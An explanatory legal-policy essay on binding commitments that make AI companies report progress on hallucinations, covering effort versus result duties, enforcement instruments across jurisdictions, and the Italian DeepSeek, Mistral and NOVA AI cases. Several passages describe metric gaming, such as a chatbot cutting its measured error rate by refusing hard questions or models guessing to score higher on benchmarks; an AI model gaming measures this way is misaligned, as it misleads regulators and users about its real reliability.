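# Commitments to report technical progress as an enforcement remedy for AI harms

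## What a progress-reporting remedy is

In December 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot sometimes presents invented information as fact (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised to reduce these errors. The authority made this and the company's other promises binding, while accepting that current technology cannot eliminate the errors entirely. DeepSeek had 120 days to report to the authority that it had carried out its promises.

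The arrangement is an example of a progress-reporting remedy, which is a binding duty to improve something and to report on the improvement by set dates. An agency imposes the duty or a company accepts it to end an enforcement case. Such remedies were in use before they were applied to AI. Competition authorities often make companies report periodically on the measures they have taken, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016). AI adds a difficulty because the company may not know how to make the improvement it has promised.

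### Language models and their inventions

A language model is the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns which words tend to follow others. It answers a question by producing one fragment of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the group changes quickly. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, put Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 at the top of its index of factual reliability. About a year later the leaders in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) were Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A company that makes a promise about a named model may therefore have replaced that model by the time the report is due.

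A hallucination is false or invented content that an AI model presents as fact. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training aims for a plausible continuation of the text rather than a true one, so when the model has no answer, the most likely continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DeepSeek model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

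Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misclassify valid and invalid statements. For example, birthdays have no pattern behind them, and if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most of the tests on which developers compete give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

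*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no technique can eliminate hallucinations completely. That holds for a model that tries to answer a wide range of questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors. Such a model would be useless, so a regulator who asks for fewer hallucinations is asking for a better trade-off between errors and useful answers.

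### The five parts

Suppose a company called Hearth sells a chatbot that answers questions about tenancy law. The chatbot cites a court case that does not exist in 8 of every 100 answers, and a consumer agency has begun to investigate.

A progress-reporting remedy for Hearth would have five parts. The promise is the improvement Hearth promises to make, in this case fewer invented court cases. The measure is how that improvement is judged, here by the share of answers that cite a non-existent case, using the same 2,000 questions each time. The share before the remedy starts, 8%, is the baseline. The deadline is the date by which Hearth must report, say 30 June. The checker is whoever examines the report, either the agency's own staff or an outside assessor. The sanction is what Hearth faces if it breaks the promise, misses the deadline or files a false report.

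The measure needs the most care, because two reasonable ways of counting can give opposite results. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared how often five models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of all packages named (5.02%) but the lowest as a share of all replies (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Hearth could lower its own figure the same way, by making the chatbot refuse hard questions, unless the measure also counted refusals.

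### Effort and result

A promise to improve can create a duty of effort or a duty of result. A duty of effort requires Hearth to take certain steps, and Hearth keeps its promise if it takes them, even if the harm does not decrease. A duty of result requires Hearth to reach a stated outcome, whatever steps it takes.

Contract law states the difference clearly. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, illustrates it with two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales within a year but makes only 13,000, so it has plainly failed to perform. The other promises its "best efforts" to expand sales, so it owes only what a reasonable firm of the same kind would do, such as advertising, visiting customers and providing proper service. UNIDROIT (2016) kept this rule in a later edition. These principles are written for commercial contracts and do not govern a regulator's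 settlement, but the distinction applies there too.

For Hearth, a duty of effort might read "filter the training data and retrain the model by 30 June". A duty of result might read "by 30 June, cite invented cases in no more than 3% of answers to the 2,000 questions". If Hearth did the filtering and retraining on time but the rate came out at 4.5%, it would have met the duty of effort but not the duty of result.

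Real promises are often vaguer than either of these. Hearth might undertake simply "to reduce invented cases", without saying whether it owes a result or only effort. UNIDROIT lists factors that help to decide, including the wording, the price and other terms, and the risk normally involved in reaching the outcome. A penalty clause for missing the outcome suggests a duty of result, while high risk suggests a duty of effort. For example, if 22% of past satellite launches have failed, a space agency that undertakes to put a satellite into orbit owes diligence but does not guarantee success, whereas a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on a given day must deliver them. Reducing hallucinations seems closer to launching a satellite than to delivering steel, so a loosely worded promise to reduce them would probably count as a duty of effort, even if it sounds like a promise of a result. An agency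 that wants a duty of result should therefore specify the figure to be reached.

A duty of effort still has some force. UNIDROIT expects more from a highly specialised firm chosen for its expertise than from a less sophisticated one, and by that standard a leading AI developer could not meet its duty with token steps. One settlement can also combine a duty of effort with a duty to achieve a result. Hearth might have to make an effort to reduce the overall rate of invented cases, and also guarantee a narrower result within its control, such as a working link to the source of every case it cites.

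### Two kinds of report

Reports also come in two kinds. An implementation report records that the company carried out the promised steps. Hearth might report that it removed 40,000 unreliable pages from the training data and retrained the model on 12 May, and attach the logs. Even if all of that were true, the chatbot could still be inventing cases as often as before. A report of measured progress shows how common the failure was before and after the changes. For example, Hearth might report that, on the same 2,000 questions, the number of answers citing an invented case fell from 160 (8%) to 90 (4.5%).

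The choice of report is separate from the choice of duty, and a poor match can make the remedy ineffective. If Hearth must meet a 3% rate but only has to file an implementation report, the agency can't tell from the report whether Hearth missed the target. If Hearth instead owes only effort but must publish the measured rate, a rate of 4.5% is not a breach, but the agency and Hearth's customers learn how well the filtering worked, and the next settlement in the field can start from a measured figure. DeepSeek had to file an implementation report telling the Italian authority that it had carried out its promises.

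### Why agencies accept such promises

An agency has other tools. A fine punishes past conduct but leaves the product unchanged. A ban ends the harm but also ends the service. A warning alerts users to the fault without fixing it. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes such remedies for the AI company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. An agency can also order a company to delete a model, which suits a model built on data the company had no right to use but leaves nothing to improve.

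One reason to prefer a promise of progress over a fixed target is that nobody knows what level is achievable. Artificial Analysis publishes a reliability index that runs from −100 to 100, adding points for correct answers, deducting them for wrong ones and giving no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0. A demand for a score of 20 within a year might have seemed strict then, but by late 2026 the best model scored 54, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The rate at which models invent package names hardly changed over about two years. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reported a lowest rate of 3.63% among its 2026 models, against 3.59% for the best model of 2024, although the 2026 group included small, cheap models and may understate what was possible. Both figures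 measure hallucination, but a single target for improvement would have been far too low for the index and too high for package names. A reporting duty lets the agency see some results before it sets a number.

Proving that a company broke the law is also slow. When an agency accepts commitments, which are promises a company offers to resolve the agency's concerns, it usually does so without finding a violation. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Has the Commission kicked its addiction to commitments decisions* (2016) describes how this gives the European Commission fewer procedural steps and a lower burden of proof. The company avoids both a fine and a finding that people could use to sue it for damages. The OECD adds that commitments can go further than anything the agency could have ordered after winning its case. Speed matters more when companies replace their models within months, because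 a judgment after three years may concern software that no one uses anymore.

This convenience has a legal drawback. Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, said in 2015 that it was "very important not to make a habit out of settlement", because only courts create precedents. Participants in the OECD discussion suggested keeping commitments for cases where the law is already well established. Hallucination cases do not meet that condition. The AGCM closed all three of its investigations, into DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, without finding an infringement, so none of them establishes what Italian consumer law requires of companies whose chatbots invent things.

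A reporting duty also obliges a company to share some of what it knows, provided that the agency asks for the right things. Outside firms such as Artificial Analysis count the errors of public chatbots, but they cannot easily see what went into the training data, which fixes the developer has tried, or what reducing errors further would cost. In the Italian case, the authority relied on DeepSeek's own submission for its account of the company's existing technical safeguards.

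Finally, a ban may leave users worse off than the harm does. Of every 100 answers from Hearth's chatbot, 92 cite no invented case, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may be better off using the chatbot and checking its answers than going without it. Whether this is true of a particular product depends heavily on how bad a single failure can be. The argument is persuasive when the failure is a wrong citation that a user can look up, but not when a model might, once in a million conversations, give real help to someone building a weapon, because that risk continues while everyone waits for progress.

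The main worry about the remedy is that writing a report is easier than improving the system. A lawyer could write up Hearth's data filtering in a few days. Lowering the rate of invented cases takes engineers and computing time, and may not work. In The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI said that changes to DeepSeek's interface and terms of use are relatively easy, while technical improvements are "harder to guarantee".

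Competition authorities have faced a version of this problem for years. Reports from the company save the agency money, but the OECD notes that their credibility is in question because the company is reporting on itself. A monitoring unit inside the agency is expensive, and some authorities consider it ineffective. Other authorities rely on complaints from third parties who know the market. That may work better for a public chatbot than for a secret pricing agreement, since anyone can question the chatbot and check its answers.

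A company could file a dishonest report, but it could also report accurately without having fixed the problem. If Hearth only has a duty to make an effort, and its report covers only implementation, it could file a fully accurate report on 30 June while its chatbot still invents a court case in 8 of every 100 answers.

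## How a promise to improve becomes binding

Agencies sometimes accept promises that are not legally binding, but they can punish Hearth for breaking a promise only if a legal instrument has made that promise a duty. The instrument determines who writes the terms, who may comment on them and what the penalty is for a breach. The wording determines whether the agency could prove a breach. In one American case, a court threw out an entire order because its wording was too vague.

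### American decrees and orders

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. The agency sues, the two sides negotiate terms, and a judge approves them. The company usually doesn't admit that it broke the law. When the US Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case this way, the public has 60 days to comment and the judge must find that the settlement serves the public interest. If the company later disobeys the decree, the court can hold it in contempt and impose fines with no fixed ceiling. A party that wants to change the terms over the other side's objection must show the judge that the facts or the law have changed significantly.

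The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, can issue a consent order without a judge. The company signs an agreement, the commissioners vote on it, and the public has 30 days to comment before the order becomes final. Orders in consumer cases usually last 20 years. But the FTC needs a court to punish a breach. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018) explains that a district judge may impose a penalty for each violation or, if the violation continues, for each day. The maximum penalty was $41,484 in 2018 and had risen with inflation to $53,088 by 2025. At the 2025 rate, a single breach lasting a whole year would cost the company at most about $19 million.

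How long an FTC order lasts also depends partly on whether later commissioners still want it, because the FTC can reopen its own orders. In December 2025 its two sitting commissioners set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC said that the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under a White House plan that required it to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions.

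### Commitments in the EU, Britain and Italy

In European competition cases, Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) lets a company offer commitments to meet the concerns that the European Commission has set out in a preliminary assessment. The Commission publishes a summary and gives interested third parties at least a month to comment. It can then make the commitments binding, for a specified period if it chooses, and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a similar power for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

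If the company intentionally or negligently breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous year. It can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, that means a fine of up to €100 million and a periodic penalty of up to about €137,000 a day. The fine is for breaking the commitment, so the Commission does not have to prove the original competition case.

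In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a similar procedure under section 31A of the Competition Act 1998. A business can offer commitments at any time before the CMA decides whether it broke the law. Under CMA guidance, those likely to be affected have at least 11 working days to comment, and at least six more if the business then changes its offer significantly. Once the CMA accepts the commitments, it must stop investigating the conduct they address.

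For about two decades the British sanction was weak. A UK note published by the OECD (2016) describes commitments as legally binding, but the CMA could not fine a company for breaking them and could only ask a court to order compliance. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) now lets the CMA fine a company that fails to keep its commitments "without reasonable excuse". Under the amended *Competition Act 1998*, the maximum fine since January 2025 has been 5% of turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day the failure continues.

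In the DeepSeek case, Italy's authority, the AGCM, made the company's commitments binding under Article 27(7) of the Italian Consumer Code. DeepSeek had proposed them in September 2025 and supplemented them twice. The AGCM asked the Italian communications regulator for an opinion, but its account of the procedure mentions no public consultation. The commitments have no end date. A breach can bring a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and the AGCM can suspend the business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. Because the fine does not rise with turnover, a very large company might have more to fear from the suspension.

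### Australian undertakings and data protection orders

Under section 87B of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010, a company can give the national competition and consumer regulator a written undertaking, which it can withdraw or change only with the regulator's consent. If the company breaks the undertaking, the regulator can go to the Federal Court, which may order the company to comply, to hand over what it gained from the breach and to compensate anyone who suffered a loss as a result. The section sets no fine for the breach.

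Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, the authority writes the terms. Article 58 lets a data protection authority order a company to bring its handling of personal data into line with the law, and specify how and by when. The authority must therefore first conclude that the company is breaking the law. Such an order could cover a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person, but probably not one that invents a court case involving no real people.

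| Instrument | Who proposes the terms | Breach of law found? | Who may comment | Duration | How it changes or ends | Maximum penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consent decree | Agency and company negotiate | Usually not | The public, in federal civil antitrust cases (60 days) | Set in the decree | Judge modifies or ends it | Contempt; no fixed ceiling |
| FTC consent order | FTC and company negotiate | Usually not | The public (30 days) | Usually 20 years in consumer cases | FTC reopens it | $53,088 per violation or per day (2025) |
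| EU Article 9 commitments | Company | No | Interested third parties (at least one month) | Commission may set a period | Period ends, or Commission reopens the case | 10% of yearly turnover; also 5% of daily turnover per day |
| UK section 31A commitments | Company | No | Those likely to be affected (at least 11 working days) | Until release, unless the terms set an end | CMA accepts a variation or substitute, or releases them | 5% of yearly turnover plus 5% of daily turnover per day |
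| Italian Article 27(7) commitments | Company | No | Communications regulator consulted in the DeepSeek case | Unlimited in the DeepSeek case | AGCM reopens the case | €10 million; suspension for up to 30 days if repeated |
| Australian section 87B undertaking | Company, often after negotiation | Not required | No general right to comment | Set in the undertaking | Company changes or withdraws it with the regulator's consent | No set fine; court can order surrender of gains and compensation |
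| GDPR Article 58 order | Authority | Yes | Company; affected people can go to court | Set in the order | Authority or court changes it | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Changing or ending a commitment

The European Commission can reopen a case after accepting a company's commitments if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks them, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The AGCM listed almost the same grounds in its DeepSeek decision. Reopening a case revives the whole dispute, which is drastic when the only problem is an outdated test.

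British law is gentler. Under Part I of the Competition Act, the CMA may let a company vary or replace its commitments if the new terms address the CMA's current concerns. It can also release the company from its commitments if the company asks, or if the CMA has reasonable grounds to believe that its concerns no longer arise. In practice, the CMA generally grants a company's request only if those concerns have gone.

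For example, the CMA accepted commitments from Google in February 2022, when Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. Advertisers use these small files to follow people from one website to another, and the CMA feared that removing them would put rival advertising firms at a disadvantage. Google later dropped the plan, and in May 2025 it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen respondents to the consultation objected, several because Google might change its mind again.

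The CMA released Google from its commitments anyway. It rejected the argument that it had to show that none of its concerns "could still arise" (CMA, 2025). It was enough that Google no longer planned the conduct that had caused those concerns. The CMA relied on Google's public announcements and correspondence, and pointed out that it could fine the company for giving it false information. It considered keeping or varying the commitments but decided that the burden of monitoring them was no longer justified.

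A company can therefore get out of a progress-reporting remedy by withdrawing the product, even if everyone who responds to the consultation objects. If Hearth retired its chatbot in May, a regulator applying the British test might well release the company from its commitment before the June report was due. If Hearth launched a new chatbot with the same fault a year later, the regulator might have to start again. An agency can reduce this risk by writing the commitment to cover any successor product.

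### LabMD and the specificity rule

LabMD was an American laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file of personal details about 9,300 people, including social security numbers. In 2016 the FTC found that LabMD's data security as a whole was an unfair practice. It ordered the company to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order would last until at least 2036.

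In June 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law and considered only whether the order was enforceable. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018), by the law firm Orrick, notes that this point took up only six pages of the two sides' combined briefs.

Rule 65(d) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail the acts it requires or forbids. The rule is meant to give fair warning, because a court should not punish anyone for disobeying a command they could not understand. Tjoflat applied the same standard to an FTC order, even though it is not an injunction, because the penalties are similarly severe.

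To show why the LabMD order failed, Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD has not adopted some security measure, "x", and so its programme is not reasonably designed. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the required clear and convincing evidence. A judge who ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. If x then proved inadequate, the FTC could come back for "y" and later "z", until the court was in effect managing the company.

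The FTC could have avoided the problem with a narrower order. Tjoflat suggested that a command to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

One criticism of the ruling is that courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and Tjoflat traced the FTC's own standard to negligence law. A good answer is that a negligence case usually decides who pays for harm that has already happened, while an order threatens penalties for future disobedience, so the company needs to know in advance what it must do. Still, the ruling's reasoning seems to go too far in extreme cases. If LabMD had removed every password and firewall, no competent expert would have called its security reasonable, and a judge would hardly have needed a list of measures to see that it had violated the order.

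The decision also concerned an order that LabMD had fought. A company that signs a consent order normally gives up its right to challenge it in court, so vagueness may not come up until the FTC asks for a penalty. The company could still argue at that stage, the one Tjoflat imagined, that the order is too vague, but a judge might have less sympathy if the company had helped write it.

### "Reduce" and "best efforts"

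Suppose Hearth signs an order to "reduce invented court cases". The direction is clear, but the order sets no amount, test or date. Hearth could argue that it had complied if bad answers fell from 160 to 159 out of 2,000, a change that chance alone could produce. If the agency used a different set of questions and found that the rate had risen, the judge would again have two experts who disagreed and nothing in the order to decide between them.

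A promise to use "best efforts" has a different weakness. It is judged by what a reasonable firm of the same kind would do, which is close to the standard that made the LabMD order unenforceable. The agency might say that a reasonable firm would have checked every citation against a database of judgments, and Hearth's expert might say that this was too slow or expensive. Such uncertainty is manageable in contract law, where a court usually decides afterwards whether one side owes the other money. In an American enforcement case, however, the agency would have to show that Hearth had disobeyed a clear command.

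The agency can solve the problem without demanding a particular result, because a duty of effort can also be specific. An example is "by 30 June, check every citation against the named database and delete any case that does not appear there". A judge could decide whether Hearth had complied with that duty, just as with the 3% limit on the 2,000 questions, which is a duty of result.

If the agency leaves the promise vague but sets a firm date for the report, the reporting duty may be the only part it can enforce. A court could punish Hearth for filing its report late but not for failing to improve its chatbot.

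European commitments do not fall under Rule 65(d), but the authority still has to show what the company failed to do. According to *Are Commitments Gaining Favor in UK Cartel Cases*, by the law firm Steptoe, the UK's CMA generally refuses commitments if compliance or effectiveness would be difficult to monitor. A bare promise to "reduce" a failure fits that standard poorly, but Italy's AGCM accepted one from DeepSeek that included no figure.

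### Fixed duties with adjustable details

The usual defence of looser terms is that specific ones go out of date. A list of security measures written in 2016 would have been a poor guide to protecting data in 2036. An order requiring Hearth to use a particular filtering program could leave it maintaining that program long after better ones appeared, using money it could have spent fixing the fault.

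One way around this is to fix how the company must behave while leaving the choice of technology open. Google's commitments to the CMA took this approach for advertising tools that were still in development. Google had to consult other firms, involve the CMA and the data protection regulator in the design, avoid favouring its own advertising business and report on its compliance. None of these duties depended on which technical design Google chose. As with any duty of effort, though, a company can meet all of these duties and still release a faulty product.

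After losing the LabMD case, the FTC kept the general duty to run a security programme in its data-security orders but, from 2019, added specific safeguards such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. Some later orders require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but let the company use an equivalent method if a responsible person approves it in writing and explains why it is at least as secure. The company can then adopt a better method without renegotiating the order.

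An agency can also set the terms to expire. Paul, Weiss' *UK CMA Updates and Consolidates Guidance on Its Wide-Reaching Markets Regime* describes what the CMA can now do in market investigations, a separate British procedure that looks at whole markets. The CMA can test some remedies before settling on one, remove those that are outdated or ineffective, and include "sunset clauses" that end a remedy on a set date. A sunset clause forces the agency to reconsider whether the remedy makes sense, although a company may be tempted to wait it out.

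The LabMD ruling does not prevent changes of this kind. Tjoflat objected to a judge changing the terms at the hearing where the company was already facing punishment. A party can ask the court to modify an injunction, as long as the other side has notice and a chance to respond.

Hearth's order could follow the same principle. The main text would fix the 3% limit, the date and the method of counting, and leave Hearth to choose how to reach the limit. An annex would list the 2,000 questions. Each year the agency could replace some of them as tenancy law changed, after giving Hearth 30 days to object. The new list would apply only to later reports. The agency would need staff who could judge whether the new questions were as hard as the old ones, because easier questions could let Hearth get below 3% without improving its chatbot.

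## DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations

The AGCM opened its investigation into DeepSeek in April 2025. According to *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, the AGCM alleged that DeepSeek had failed to tell users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its models could hallucinate. The AGCM did not allege that the models hallucinated too often.

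DeepSeek already displayed two short warnings, both in English even when the user wrote in Italian. One appeared below the text box and read "Generated by AI, for reference only". The other was similar and appeared in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek told the AGCM that these warnings were sufficient.

### Warnings, translation and training

DeepSeek nevertheless offered to replace the line below the text box with a permanent banner in Italian that would read, in English, "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." The same warning would appear on the sign-up page, and answers on sensitive subjects would carry a shorter one. DeepSeek would also translate its terms of use into Italian, including the part about hallucinations, and show them to anyone connecting from Italy. The AGCM noted that this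 would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for a particular country.

In the commitments annexed to the decision (*Formulario impegni*, 2025), DeepSeek also promised workshops and continuing support to teach the relevant parts of its business about Italian consumer law. The AGCM did not discuss this training in its reasoning, but it made the whole annex binding.

Most of these promises are easy to check. Anyone in Italy can open the site and see whether the banner is there.

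### The technical promise

DeepSeek also promised to work on the errors themselves, at three stages of a model's life. In the first, pre-training, it would filter out low-quality data, because a model trained on unreliable text tends to give wrong answers.

DeepSeek would use two methods during post-training, when developers adjust a model that can already write fluently. The first is to train the model on specially written question-and-answer pairs. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a separate program called a reward model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's reward model gives hallucinated answers a low score, but this helps only as far as the reward model can recognise them.

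Once the model is in use, it would search the internet for current information and give priority to authoritative sources.

DeepSeek described most of the measures as existing practice or finished work, although the AGCM wrote that the company "will carry out" the data filtering.

| Measure | Status in DeepSeek's own wording |
|---|---|
| Workshops on Italian consumer law | Promised for the future |
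| Filtering of pre-training data | Existing strategy |
| Question-and-answer pairs | Promised in one passage, already built in another |
| Reward model that penalises hallucinations | Already optimised |
| Live internet search | Already available |
| Priority for authoritative sources | Already part of the search system's design |

DeepSeek had also told the AGCM in its defence that it was continually improving its training data and that its models already looked up outside sources. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company described its data filtering to the public as well.

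A promise to continue existing work has some value when the commitments have no end date. If DeepSeek stopped filtering its data in 2028, the AGCM could argue that DeepSeek had broken its promise. But continuing the same work gives little reason to expect fewer hallucinations. The clearest new technical duty is to write question-and-answer pairs, and DeepSeek did not say how many it would write.

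The live search part of the promise benefits only users who switch the function on, and even then DeepSeek doesn't search the internet for every question. The AGCM pointed this out in a dispute with AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. AGCOM had declined to give the opinion the AGCM requested because it considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine and claimed the case for itself under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed, and tested the point by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was.

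### What DeepSeek left undefined

DeepSeek said it would address four kinds of hallucination: search, rewriting, legal and behavioural. It defined none of them, so two testers could easily count different things. A legal hallucination is presumably an invented law or court case, and a rewriting hallucination may be a false detail that the model adds when it rephrases a text. It is hard to guess what a behavioural hallucination is.

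The commitments also contain no baseline, test questions, target or duty to repeat a measurement. The AGCM described the aim as fewer hallucinations "on average in absolute value", which is ambiguous because the absolute number depends on how much people use the chatbot. If DeepSeek cut its rate from 10% to 5% while its traffic grew from 1 million answers a month to 3 million, the number of hallucinated answers would rise from 100,000 to 150,000 a month. The AGCM probably meant the average per answer, but DeepSeek and the AGCM could each choose the reading that suited them.

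The promise looks like a duty of effort. DeepSeek undertook to prepare the question-and-answer pairs to reduce hallucinations further, so the reduction is the purpose of the work and not a guaranteed outcome. The AGCM could act if DeepSeek prepared no pairs at all, but it would struggle to prove a breach if DeepSeek prepared them and its models still hallucinated as often as before.

### What DeepSeek had to report

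DeepSeek promised to carry out the measures within 90 days of the decision, by 16 March 2026. It would also file compliance reports on the warnings, the training and the technical work by that date. These reports were separate from the notice of implementation that it had to send the AGCM within 120 days.

The report on the technical work only has to show that DeepSeek has implemented it. DeepSeek could probably do that with a sample of the question-and-answer pairs and a description of its filtering, without giving any error rates. The 90-day period is also a poor fit for the data filtering, because filtering can only help a model that DeepSeek trains afterwards, and the commitments set no date for releasing one.

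The commitments do not require DeepSeek to publish its reports. The AGCM published the decision in its weekly bulletin on 5 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). When the AGCM announced the outcome of all three of its hallucination cases on 30 April, it linked to each decision and each set of commitments, but not to any compliance report. It stated that the permanent warnings were now in place. It said only that DeepSeek had agreed to invest in the technology, and gave no figure for hallucinations before or after.

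### Why the AGCM accepted so little detail

The AGCM held that the warnings and the translation were enough by themselves to answer its charge, so it did not need the technical promise to close the case. It welcomed the technical work as an addition and called it an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, but there is no agreed way to interpret the result.

The Mistral case confirms that the technical promise was optional. In February 2026 the AGCM (2026) closed an investigation into the same kind of conduct by Mistral, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat, without asking the company to reduce its error rate. The regulator concluded, in almost the same words as in the DeepSeek decision, that consumers would be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service.

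Mistral AI's promises were much more exact. Its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* allowed one day to add a new warning to the website, one week to add one to the app and four months to translate the whole site into Italian. The company described its commitments as concrete, precise and easy to verify, which seems fair. But by December 2025, two months before the decision, it had already done everything except the translation, so the commitments mostly made existing changes permanent.

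The third case concerned NOVA AI, a service run by the Turkish company ScaleUp that gives users access to several other companies' models. The AGCM objected that NOVA AI gave no warning about hallucinations and that its description of which models a subscriber would get was confusing. In its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, ScaleUp promised warnings and terms of use in Italian, and a clearer account of its free and paid versions. A promise like DeepSeek's makes sense only for a company that controls the model, and ScaleUp could hardly have promised to filter the training data of other companies' models.

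The AGCM's approach is defensible. Its charge concerned poor information, so it might not have been able to order DeepSeek to retrain anything even if it had won. DeepSeek had also reserved the right to change or withdraw its proposal, and a demand for error rates might have led it to drop the technical part. On this view, the technical part was an extra that the AGCM gained without giving anything up.

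The weakness of this defence is that DeepSeek could have reported a baseline without committing to a target. The AGCM could have asked it to run the same Italian questions in December and again in March, and to report both results. If the hallucination rate had not fallen, DeepSeek might have been embarrassed, but it would not have been in breach.

### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

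A 2024 settlement in Texas dealt with how a company defines and discloses its hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells AI tools that help hospitals with documentation. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations that were each below one in 100,000. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

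Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the attorney general. If it advertises a figure like its hallucination rate, it must disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. The settlement involved no payment, and Paxton called it the first of its kind. Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it stood by its hallucination rate and that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The assurance lasts five years, but the attorney general can cancel it after one year if Pieces asks.

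The definition of "severe" matters because a company can lower its severe error rate by classing fewer errors as severe. The method matters too, since an outsider would have to check hundreds of thousands of documents to confirm a rate as low as one in 100,000.

The Texas settlement does not require Pieces to make fewer errors, so similar terms would not have been enough in the DeepSeek case. But a disclosure rule like the settlement's would have filled a gap there by requiring DeepSeek to explain how it defined and counted search, rewriting, legal and behavioural hallucinations.

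### Measurements of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek was comparing its models' hallucination rates before it made its promise. In May 2025 it released R1-0528, an update of its R1 model, and announced that hallucinations had fallen by about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising, as GDN Online and Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities* both reported. Rewriting is one of the four kinds of hallucination that DeepSeek named to the AGCM four months later, so the company could probably have supplied a baseline for that kind with little extra work.

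The announcement alone would not have been a sufficient baseline. A 50% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to users. DeepSeek also chose the tasks and counted the hallucinations itself.

DeepSeek's description of the same update claimed a reduced hallucination rate, but another of the company's own results seems to be evidence against this. *DeepSeek 更新 DeepSeek-R1-0528,性能强劲直追OpenAI o3*, a Chinese post that reproduces the company's test results, reports that the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 30.1% to 27.8%.

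Both could be true. Out of 1,000 such questions, R1 would get about 301 right and R1-0528 about 278. If R1 attempted every question and R1-0528 declined to answer 200, R1 would give about 699 wrong answers and R1-0528 about 522. The share of correct answers does not measure how often either model declined, so it cannot be used to tell whether hallucinations rose or fell. Recalling a fact is also a different task from rewriting text the user supplied.

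All these figures date from before the commitments, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek kept its promise. An independent laboratory could get closer to an answer by putting the same Italian questions to an older and a newer DeepSeek model, since DeepSeek offers its models as open source and outsiders can download both. The older model's answers would provide the missing baseline even now, whereas outsiders usually lose access to a closed model once its developer retires it.

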